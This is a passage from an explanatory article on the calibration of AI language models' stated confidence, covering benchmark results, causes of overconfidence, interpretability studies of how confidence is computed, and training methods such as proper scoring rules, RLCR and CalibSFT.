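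The errors have fallen over time, but much of the drop is due to higher accuracy. A model that always states 90% has an error of 85 if it gets 5% of the questions right and 45 if it gets 45% right, even though it is no better at noticing its mistakes. In August 2025, the leading model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page had an accuracy of 25.3% and an error of 50, which is 25 points lower than if it had always stated 100%. The leader in September 2026 had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39, only 6 points lower than if it had always stated 100%.

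HLE also makes models look worse than they are in everyday use. The organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, so the test has an unusual number of questions on which models are confidently wrong. Some of its official answers may also be incorrect. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had incorrect answers, which would be at most about 5% of the whole test.

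### Easier questions and smaller models

On more ordinary questions, some of the same models do much better. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. These were spatial puzzles, calculations, questions about the exact wording of well-known books, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models stated a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 stands for a pure guess among four options. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of

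(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model that guesses at random and states 25% gets 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367, and nearly all of its numbers were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100. Accuracy also improves the Brier score, but it does not fully explain the good results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time, so its numbers must have tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

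Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question but heavily overconfident on HLE. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern across commercial models, which were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A model's calibration error on one test therefore may not apply to other questions.

Small open models do worst at stating their confidence. Cacioli reports that when a simple prompt asks for a percentage, chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum in more than 90% of their answers. On 1,000 trivia questions, Gemma 3 4B did this in 97.7% of its answers and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the answer's first token. The probabilities therefore contained information about correctness that the stated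 number lacked.

A review of nine recent model releases found no calibration results in the developers' technical reports and model cards.

### Imitation of how people write percentages

A model learns to write percentages from text by people, who often write "I'm 95% sure" and rarely "I'm 35% sure". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, therefore argues that models have learned how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they express it. Xiong and colleagues also suggested imitation as a possible cause. The preference for multiples of five and the effect of assigned identities both fit this explanation.

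But models are more overconfident than people, so imitation alone doesn't explain their overconfidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people with about the same accuracy as the more advanced models were far less overconfident. The two groups were similarly biased on answers given with certainty, but the models' bias grew sharply compared with people's when confidence was lower.

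Moore's results could come from imitation, since people also tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, but they could also come from a model stating nearly the same confidence every time. A model that always states 85% is 35 points overconfident on a test where it gets 50% right and 10 points underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. Xu and colleagues found that their three models responded less to the difficulty of a task than people do, which fits the second explanation.

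### Post-training that favors assured answers

Human raters' preference for confident answers can reward invented facts, and it may also teach a model to state high confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, testing six recent open models on three benchmarks with three measures of confidence. They conclude that instruction tuning fundamentally harms calibration.

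Stated confidence also rises after post-training. In the baseline runs of *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026), average stated confidence was 59% to 67% for the base model Qwen2.5 7B, depending on the test, and 88% for its chat version. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 19% to 52% for the base model and 88% for the chat version. The wide range for the Llama base model shows how unstable these numbers are before post-training. These averages can't prove overconfidence by themselves, because a higher number is justified if the chat version is more accurate.

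Post-training can also make models underconfident. In *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, Schwarz (2026) describes AI forecasting systems that are too cautious, including one based on Claude Opus 4.6, and says that training against overconfidence may contribute. Claude Opus 4.6 was also underconfident in *ConfidenceBench*. Together, these results suggest that developers' choices matter more than anything inherent in post-training.

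### Commitment to an answer already given

In a normal chat, the model's own answer is already in the context when it states its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether that confidence depends on who appears to have written the answer. The models assigned up to 26% higher confidence to an answer in their own turn than to the identical answer in the user's turn, an effect the researchers call ownership bias.

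*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect in more detail, mainly with Gemma 3 12B. The model had to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second message then invited it to choose again. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. The second message could also contain a made-up opinion attributed to another model with a given accuracy.

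When there was no advice and the first answer was hidden, the model's confidence in that answer was almost perfectly calibrated. When the answer was visible and there was still no advice, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high, although it had no new information, and it never changed its answer. Across all types of advice, it changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden.

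The model wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown. In an easier task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It then gave a different answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its first answer unchanged.

These results don't directly address stated confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities of the tokens "a" and "b" and never asked the model for a number. A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), compares the two measures. The log-probabilities tracked whether the answer was correct, while the stated number mostly reflected how ready the model was to commit to an answer. If this holds for other models, a high stated number is of little help in judging whether an answer is right.

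### Overreaction to contradiction

The same experiments with the latitudes show that contradiction has too much influence on a model. Suppose a model is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. Bayes' rule gives the new confidence in the first answer:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

The model should become less sure but keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as the rule requires. In this example, its confidence would fall from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch answers. Agreement changed its confidence by almost exactly the right amount, 1.095 times what the rule requires.

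With two options, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma 3 12B switched much earlier.

| Accuracy of the adviser | Should switch if its confidence is below | Usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The prompt explained that an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, but the model still usually abandoned answers when its confidence in them was 77% or lower.

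When the model could see its first answer, the two biases partly canceled out. It switched answers in 39.2% of cases after opposing advice, compared with 85.0% when its first answer was hidden, and its final confidence was 9 points too high instead of 30 points too low. Kumaran and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) report that both biases occur in different models, and in reasoning tasks as well as factual questions. Asking "Are you sure?" may therefore be a bad test, because a model that treats the question as disagreement may abandon a correct answer without any new evidence.

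Opposition does not always have this effect. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models hold 60 debates and privately rate their chances of winning after each of three rounds. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to about 100, but both sides tended to expect to win. An opponent's arguments affect a model less than a short piece of advice does, perhaps because a debater has a position to defend.

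### Prompts that improve the number

Tian and colleagues found that models were better calibrated when they listed several possible answers, each with a probability. In a list such as "Canberra 70%, Sydney 25%, Melbourne 5%", raising Canberra to 95% would leave only 5% for the other two cities. A model that names only one answer doesn't have to assign any probability to alternatives. Listing several answers makes the reply slightly longer, and the method fails if the correct answer isn't on the list, because the listed answers may still receive all of the probability.

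In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but high effort brought no further gain, with a score of 0.121. Part of the improvement may come from better answers. Moore also found that reasoning models give more nuanced estimates.

Miao and Ungar, however, report that solving a problem and rating confidence in the same reply worsens miscalibration. Their evidence comes from the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter base model, so it may not apply to large reasoning models. Their finding is still a reason to try separate requests for the two tasks. Reasoning also lengthens the output more than the other changes to a single prompt do, and may add thousands of tokens.

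**A fresh context.** One possible remedy for the ownership bias is to present the answer as if the user had written it and then ask how likely it is to be correct. This takes one extra request and no retraining, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it improved calibration by up to 26%. A chatbot user can do the same by opening a new chat and pasting in the question and the answer. The wording should be neutral, because a model may agree with a claim the user seems to believe or overreact to one the user seems to doubt.

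**Averaging over samples.** Repeating the question and averaging the stated numbers removes the randomness of a single draw, but it can't correct a bias that all the numbers share. Suppose that six of ten replies name Canberra with 95% confidence, three name Sydney with 90%, and one names Melbourne with 80%. The simple average is 92%, although four of the ten replies contradict the other six. Xiong and colleagues also tried methods that take agreement into account. One of them divides the confidence for an answer by the total for all answers:

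(6 × 95) / (6 × 95 + 3 × 90 + 1 × 80) = 62%

This is very close to the 60% share of replies that name Canberra, so nearly all of the improvement comes from agreement between replies rather than from the stated numbers. The method requires ten answers instead of one, and it still gives a high score to an error that the model repeats every time.

Researchers have also looked for the cause inside the network. For example, *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) identified circuits that inflate the stated confidence in two chat models.

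### Correcting the numbers with graded questions

A model's stated confidence may distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well even if it always falls between 90% and 100%. Anyone who has a set of questions with known answers can then correct the numbers without changing the model. Suppose the model answers 1,000 such questions with the following invented results.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
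|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 95% | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| 100% | 300 | 270 | 90% |

The average confidence is 95% and the accuracy 60%, so the ECE is 0.35. Yet the AUROC is 0.76, because the model is right more often when it states a higher number. The correction replaces each stated number with the model's accuracy when it stated that number, so 90% becomes 30%, 95% becomes 60%, and 100% becomes 90%. On new questions of the same kind, the ECE should then be close to 0. The AUROC stays at 0.76 because the correction keeps the numbers in the same order.

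Researchers call the graded questions held-out data because they are separate from the questions the corrected numbers will be used on. The set has to be large enough to measure accuracy precisely. The standard error of the measured 30% accuracy is about 3 percentage points with 300 answers at a given number, but about 8 with 30 answers.

A common alternative for token probabilities is to fit a temperature. Kumaran and colleagues did this for Gemma 3 12B with 40,000 latitude questions. The best temperature was 3.3, which turns a 99% probability for one of two options into 80%, and it left an ECE of 0.09. A temperature would not be enough for the stated numbers in the example, because it only pulls them towards 50% and could never turn 90% into 30%.

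Correcting a model's stated confidence can't add information that the original numbers lack. For Gemma 3 4B on the trivia questions, a correction would change almost all the stated numbers to about 57%, which is accurate on average but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

People without graded questions can at least watch for unusually low numbers. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a researcher recommends asking chatbots how confident they are, because low stated confidence is a good reason to distrust an answer. In the example above, "90%" is such a warning, but a user who hadn't seen the table would be unlikely to recognize it.

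The correction can also fail on a new subject. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions on a harder subject and 1,000 on an easier one, and states each confidence number as often as before.

| | Original questions | Harder subject | Easier subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it states 90% | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| Accuracy when it states 95% | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Accuracy when it states 100% | 90% | 60% | 98% |
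| ECE of the stated numbers | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| ECE after the correction | 0 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

On the harder subject, the corrected numbers are better than the originals but still 27 points too high on average. On the easier subject, the original numbers were nearly right, and the correction makes them 29 points too low. The ranking stays the same in both cases, so a user could still check the answers with the lowest numbers first.

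Real models are likely to behave similarly, because their stated numbers change too little with difficulty. Anyone who relies on corrected numbers therefore needs graded questions from the same subject and of similar difficulty, and has to repeat the procedure whenever the developer updates the model or the wording of the prompt changes.

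## How a stated confidence is computed, and attempts to correct it

Replacing "95%" with the accuracy found on graded questions helps the reader, but the model still writes "95%". To change what it writes, a developer has to change the process that produces the number, which researchers have only recently begun to trace inside the network. The number could come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from a separate assessment of the answer, or simply from the numbers that often follow such a request in the training data.

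If a model's stated confidence comes from token probabilities, those probabilities should predict it closely. If the stated number is only plausible text, it should hardly depend on the answer. If the network assesses the answer separately, its internal state should predict the number better than token probabilities do, and changing that state should change the number.

### A judgment that forms before the request

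Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these predictions mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google DeepMind, where all six researchers work. The model first answered trivia questions. For each one, a second prompt gave it the question, its answer, a line break, and instructions to rate its confidence with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model had to give the phrase without any reasoning. It got 77.4% of 7,858 questions right, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

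The line break is important because of how information moves through the network. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and after each layer the network holds a long list of numbers, the activations, at every token position. A mechanism called attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, but never back. At the line break, the network has therefore processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If confidence information is already there and affects the rating later, the network must have computed it without a request. (The prompt does begin by announcing an answer that the model gave before, which may hint at an evaluation.)

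One way the researchers looked for this information was steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations at one position. To get these numbers, they took the average activations for 25 answers the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply reflect whether the answers were correct. Adding the difference at the line break raised the model's ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. This effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering worked best in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, just before the rating, and had no effect at the token right after the line break.

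Patching restores part of a damaged computation. The researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials, which removed the information about the answer, and the rating dropped to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. This recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence at the line break in layer 25, but none at the next token.

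The activations at the line break might still encode the answer and not the confidence in it. To rule this out, the researchers swapped these activations between questions of similar length. When activations from a question with a low confidence rating replaced those from a question with a high one, the high rating fell. The reverse swap raised the low rating. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings.

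Attention blocking cuts the connection between two positions. For this test, the researchers blocked attention across 12 layers at a time and used a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9.

| Connection cut | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the token after the line break to the final colon (control) | About 10% | – |
| From the question and answer to the final colon | About 10% | – |
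| From the line break to the final colon | About 21% | 30–36 |
| From the answer to the line break | About 20% | 22–28 |

Information about the answer therefore reaches the line break first, and the final position gets it from there rather than directly from the answer. With the original prompt, cutting the direct connection between the line break and the final colon had no effect, probably because the information could still pass through the more than 100 tokens in between. When the researchers blocked every later position from using the line break, about 20% of the ratings changed.

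Kumaran and colleagues call this process cached retrieval, in which the network stores an assessment right after the answer and retrieves it when prompted for a rating. They describe it as the dominant mechanism but not the only one. About four in five ratings stayed the same even under the most effective cut in the table, so there must be other routes too.

The line break played the same role when Gemma gave numbers from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It also played this role in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. The results for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, were less clear. Patching and swapping worked, but replacing the activations at the line break with an average, which had disrupted Gemma's ratings, had no effect. In Magistral, the confidence information built up over the chain of thought and peaked at its last token, so the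 final position could apparently get it from there.

### More than token probabilities, but not more accurate

To test whether the rating merely reflects token probabilities, the researchers summarized the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including the average, the lowest value and the first token's value. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. (Always guessing the average rating would explain 0%, and perfect predictions would explain 100%.) Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%.

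The 38% depends on how the fit is done. In a related analysis with a different setting, the activations at the line break alone explained about 75%, compared with about 20% for those just before the answer. Steering, patching and averaging at the position just before the answer had no effect on the rating. That position produces the first answer token, so it should have mattered most if the rating came from the process that generates the answer.

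Stated confidence in these models is therefore related to the answer, but it isn't a readout of token probabilities. The ratings were slightly worse than the answer's average log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The network uses information that the token probabilities lack, but some of that information may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

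The rating also depends on the prompt. Gemma had already rated its answers when it first gave them, using a prompt with the rating instructions at the start. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63, so one explains only about 40% of the variance in the other. Both prompts used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't account for the difference. Kumaran and colleagues did not test small changes in wording, or instructions to sound confident or unsure.

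### Accuracy and stated confidence point in different directions

Miao and Ungar studied why a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy. They worked mainly with base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's activations. One probe predicted how often a model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that asked only for an answer. Another predicted the confidence a model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. For Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions, and the second explained up to 85%.

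The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer, so the activations can move a long way toward higher stated confidence with almost no movement toward higher accuracy.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are also almost at right angles, so a cosine near 0 shows the absence of a connection, not a special arrangement. The average angle between sets of ten directions for each quantity was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with about 79.1 degrees between random sets. Two quantities with separate directions can still rise and fall together from question to question, much as height and shoe size are separate measurements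 that usually increase together.

A second analysis took the difference in average activations between high and low confidence and compared it with the difference between high and low accuracy. The cosine between the two differences rose to 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, and fell to −0.63 when it asked for a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the name may be misleading. Their combined prompt required the model to give the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The change must therefore come from the request to solve the problem.

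### Components that raise the number

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that make stated confidence too high. They used chat versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured confidence as the average logit of high numbers (70 to 99) minus the average logit of low ones (0 to 30).

The researchers collected wrong answers and replaced each with the correct one, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. In many cases the model stated lower confidence, even though the answer was now right. They used these cases to trace which components had raised the stated confidence. In both models, the components that mattered most were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total,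 removed 74–79% of the difference between the logits of high and low confidence numbers.

A control experiment with Qwen2.5 3B shows what these components respond to. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

| Replacement for the wrong answer | Example | Average change in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Politician | −8.50 |
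| Correct answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated words of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell about as much for "politician" as for "board game". The components apparently respond to whether the model chose an answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer is true. This fits the earlier latitude experiments, in which Gemma 3 12B was too confident in its first answer when that answer was visible to it.

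This conclusion is limited because Zhao and colleagues traced the components only in cases where the correct answer had lowered the model's confidence. In cases where the correct answer had raised confidence, the same method found ten entirely different components. So at least part of the network does respond to whether an answer is true, or to something correlated with its truth.

### A useful assessment, badly reported

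The three studies seem to conflict on what a stated confidence represents. Kumaran and colleagues describe an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Miao and Ungar describe a direction unrelated to accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues describe a mechanism largely insensitive to correctness. An AUROC of 0.71 is hard to explain if stated confidence has no connection to accuracy.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the experiments. Gemma 3 27B rated an answer already in its context, while Miao and Ungar's models rated a question before answering it, so they had no answer to assess. Zhao and colleagues selected confident errors, in which the stated confidence is wrong by definition, and their models were about a ninth the size of Gemma.

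The findings are also consistent with a two-stage process. The network first forms a useful but imperfect assessment of its answer, right after giving it. Components in later layers then turn that assessment into a number and push the number upward. The depths at which Kumaran and colleagues found their effects are compatible with this process, but no published work appears to test both stages in the same model. Entropy neurons, which flatten the next-token probabilities, act only in the final layer, so they can't be the source of the assessment.

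Gemma 3 4B shows how much information about correctness a model can lose in the second stage. Cacioli trained probes on its activations while it answered trivia questions. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and position, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence. But a probe can only show that information is present, not that the network uses it. In Gemma 3 27B, probes could also read confidence at the token after the line break, where steering had no effect.

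### Changing the activations

If a model's internal assessment is better than its stated confidence, a developer could correct the stated confidence directly. Miao and Ungar first use a probe to estimate the model's chance of solving a problem. Then, while the model states its confidence, they steer its activations with the strength that on average makes the stated confidence match the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. The reductions are by factors of about 4, 11 and 3, a wider range than the four to seven that Miao and Ungar claim.

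The probe needs graded questions for training. Once it has estimated a 40% chance that an answer is correct, steering only makes the model write "40%", so a developer could show users the probe's estimate instead. The reported results also average 50 ratings per question, which would be impractical for a chatbot to collect for each reply.

A steering direction found on one subject can also change a model's confidence on others, though more in some models than in others. A direction from mathematics problems could set Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence on trivia questions anywhere from 6% to 77%, compared with 24% without steering. For Qwen2.5 7B, the range was only 53% to 64%. Directions from base models also worked in their chat versions. But Miao and Ungar report better calibration only for mathematics. On other subjects, any improvement would depend on whether the probe still estimates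 accuracy correctly.

Zhao and colleagues steered the ten components that inflate confidence by subtracting the same average difference for every question, so the method needs no separate estimate for each one. The table compares steering at its best strength with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to correct the stated numbers. Half of the graded answers were used to fit the curve and the other half to test it.

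| Model and questions | ECE as stated | ECE with best steering | ECE with Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA (facts) | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen (search queries) | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen (search queries) | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Platt scaling did better in all four cases and needs no access to the network. The researchers treat the lower ECE mainly as further evidence that these components cause overconfidence, and do not claim to beat methods like Platt scaling.

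They report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether steering helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. One comparison suggests that strong steering makes this harder. For Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved calibration, lowering ECE from 0.063 to 0.020, but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the separation probably got worse.

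The components for different sets of questions overlap, so a correction derived from one set could plausibly work on another. The paper does not report testing this directly. The best strength also varied. It was 0.5 or 0.6 in four of six combinations of model and questions, but 0.8 for Llama on MMLU.

### Scoring rules that reward honest numbers

Training can change the model permanently, so that it needs no intervention while it answers. For this, developers need a penalty that is lowest when the model states its actual chance of being right. Statisticians call such a penalty a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is one. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states c, the expected penalty is

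p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c² = p × (1 − p) + (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated number, and it is zero when c = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60% and 0.36 if it states 95%.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If training used the plain distance between the stated number and the outcome, the expected penalty for the same answer would be 0.48 if the model stated 60% but 0.40 if it stated 100%. A model trained this way would learn to state 100% whenever it was more likely right than wrong. Scoring rules serve a similar purpose to the penalties for wrong answers in tests, but they apply to the stated number instead of the decision to answer.

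A developer can use the Brier score in ordinary fine-tuning. ConfTuner, a 2025 method by Yibo Li and colleagues, does this with a version of the score adapted to tokens. The other option is reinforcement learning. RLCR, a method by Mehul Damani and colleagues, uses the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Model states 95% | Model states 10% |
|---|---|---|
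| Answer is right | 0.9975 | 0.19 |
| Answer is wrong | −0.9025 | −0.01 |

The first term, z, rewards the model for answering correctly. Without it, a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% each time and get the best possible reward. With it, a model that states its true chance p of being right gets an average reward of p², so being right more often always increases its average reward. If the reward were z alone, as in much of the training of reasoning models, the stated confidence would not affect the reward.

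### Training on a model's own success rate

Another approach is to train a model to state the confidence that repeated sampling would give. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B and registered the plan publicly before collecting the test results. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The number of right answers set the confidence in that question's training example, from 5% if none were right to 95% if all ten were.

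The method counts correct answers, which requires an answer key, although the study describes it as distilling self-consistency, meaning agreement between samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its samples agree completely, but its target confidence is 5%. Training can therefore teach the model to give low confidence to errors that agreement alone would miss. The AUROC of 0.999 reported for the ten samples is not a fair standard of comparison, because that signal is already based on the answer key.

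The registered plan allowed only questions for which the most common of the ten answers was right, so that the model would not learn false answers. The experiment failed. The AUROC of stated confidence dropped from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy on new trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the plan's rules required stopping.

The filter was the likely cause. Gemma had answered 48% of the questions correctly in all ten attempts and 36% correctly in none, and the filter removed every question it had never answered correctly. Most of the remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always writing "95%".

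In a second attempt, which was not part of the registered plan, Cacioli dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 for the entropy of the answer's first token. A control run that assigned the same targets to questions at random had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement did not come from the format of the examples.

The retrained model almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it gave 95% and 22.3% of those it gave 5%. The model had learned to sort its answers into two groups, but it was not well calibrated, since both confidences were off by about 17 or 18 points. A correction based on graded questions would fix this. Accuracy on trivia was also well below the original level, at 49.7%, so the training had changed the answers as well as the stated confidences.

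The improvement was smaller on other questions. On MMLU, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, a surprisingly large gain from training on 2,000 trivia questions. Some of that gain may come from how the answers were read, because the model wrote them in a new format and the evaluation used a different program to read them. The control model can't be used to check this, because the evaluation could read only 66 of its 498 replies. The study used one small model and one training run per condition, and the successful version still needs a registered replication.

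### Numbers that a model hardly ever writes

The failed experiment lacked examples of low confidence. Reinforcement learning can have the same problem, because a model learns only from the confidence numbers it writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, uses "confidence prior" to mean the distribution of these numbers before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B on mathematics problems. All three models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they gave high numbers to wrong answers too.

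The paper shows why this slows learning down. Let π_i be the probability that the model writes number i, u_i the average reward for that number and J the average reward over all numbers. Training then pushes the logit of number i up or down by an amount proportional to

π_i × (u_i − J)

Training only weakly reinforces a number that the model rarely writes, even if that number would lead to a higher reward than the others. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model can write only "95" or "60", and the reward is the negative Brier score.

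| Probability of writing "60" | Push toward "60" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.031 |
| 10% | 0.011 |
| 1% | 0.001 |

In practice, training estimates this push from a few samples. If the model writes "60" in 1% of its responses, a group of eight responses has a 92% chance of not including it, and training then can't compare the rewards for "60" and "95".

When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, the model kept choosing its confidence from a few high numbers. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The researchers report that AUROC did not increase during this training, yet in their results for eight mathematics tests it was 0.72 before RLCR and 0.82 after. The narrow range of numbers therefore seems to limit learning without preventing it.

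The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning starts. Like Cacioli, the researchers sample many responses per question, in this case 50, but the target also depends on the individual response:

target = ½ × (share of the 50 responses that are right) + ½ × z

If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target confidence is 80% for its right responses and 30% for its wrong ones. These targets teach the model to separate right responses from wrong ones without distorting its overall confidence, since the average over all responses is still 60%.

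Without further steps, 61% of the targets would be 0% or 100%, because the model answers many questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. CalibSFT therefore uses the same number of examples for each target value. It also includes wrong responses but trains only on their confidence numbers, so the model can learn to state low confidence in an error without learning to reproduce it. This avoids the dilemma behind Cacioli's filter.

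All training used mathematics problems. The table shows averages for Qwen3 8B on eight mathematics tests and eight other tests, such as trivia and reading comprehension.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other tests | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning for correctness only | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
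| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Rewarding only correct answers barely changed calibration on mathematics and worsened it on the other tests. The other three kinds of training lowered ECE on both groups of tests, but their improvement in AUROC carried over much less to the tests outside mathematics. CalibSFT alone reduced AUROC on those tests from 0.66 to 0.61, so the stated confidences were closer to accuracy on average but distinguished correct answers from errors less well. Adding reinforcement learning to CalibSFT reversed this loss, and the combined training raised AUROC by 0.14 on mathematics and by 0.05 on the other tests.

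The researchers repeated the comparison with four other methods that reward calibration. Starting from CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all of them on both groups of tests, although the gain in AUROC on unfamiliar tests ranged from less than 0.01 to almost 0.05. Accuracy was between one and two percentage points higher on average over the five methods. With RLCR, starting from CalibSFT also lowered the average ECE of the smaller Gemma 4 E2B over six tests from 0.23 to 0.12.

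An ECE of 0.18 on unfamiliar tests still means the stated numbers are off by 18 percentage points on average. Training on questions from more subjects might reduce the error further, but the paper's training used only mathematics questions, and its largest model had 8 billion parameters.

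## The tone of an answer and how readers take it

Most chatbot answers contain no confidence figure, so readers have to judge the model's confidence from the wording. "I think the capital is Sydney" seems less sure than "The capital is Sydney". Phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely that" are hedges, and researchers use the word decisiveness for how sure a wording sounds. In current models, decisiveness is only weakly related to confidence, so it is a poor guide to it.

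### Where the tone comes from

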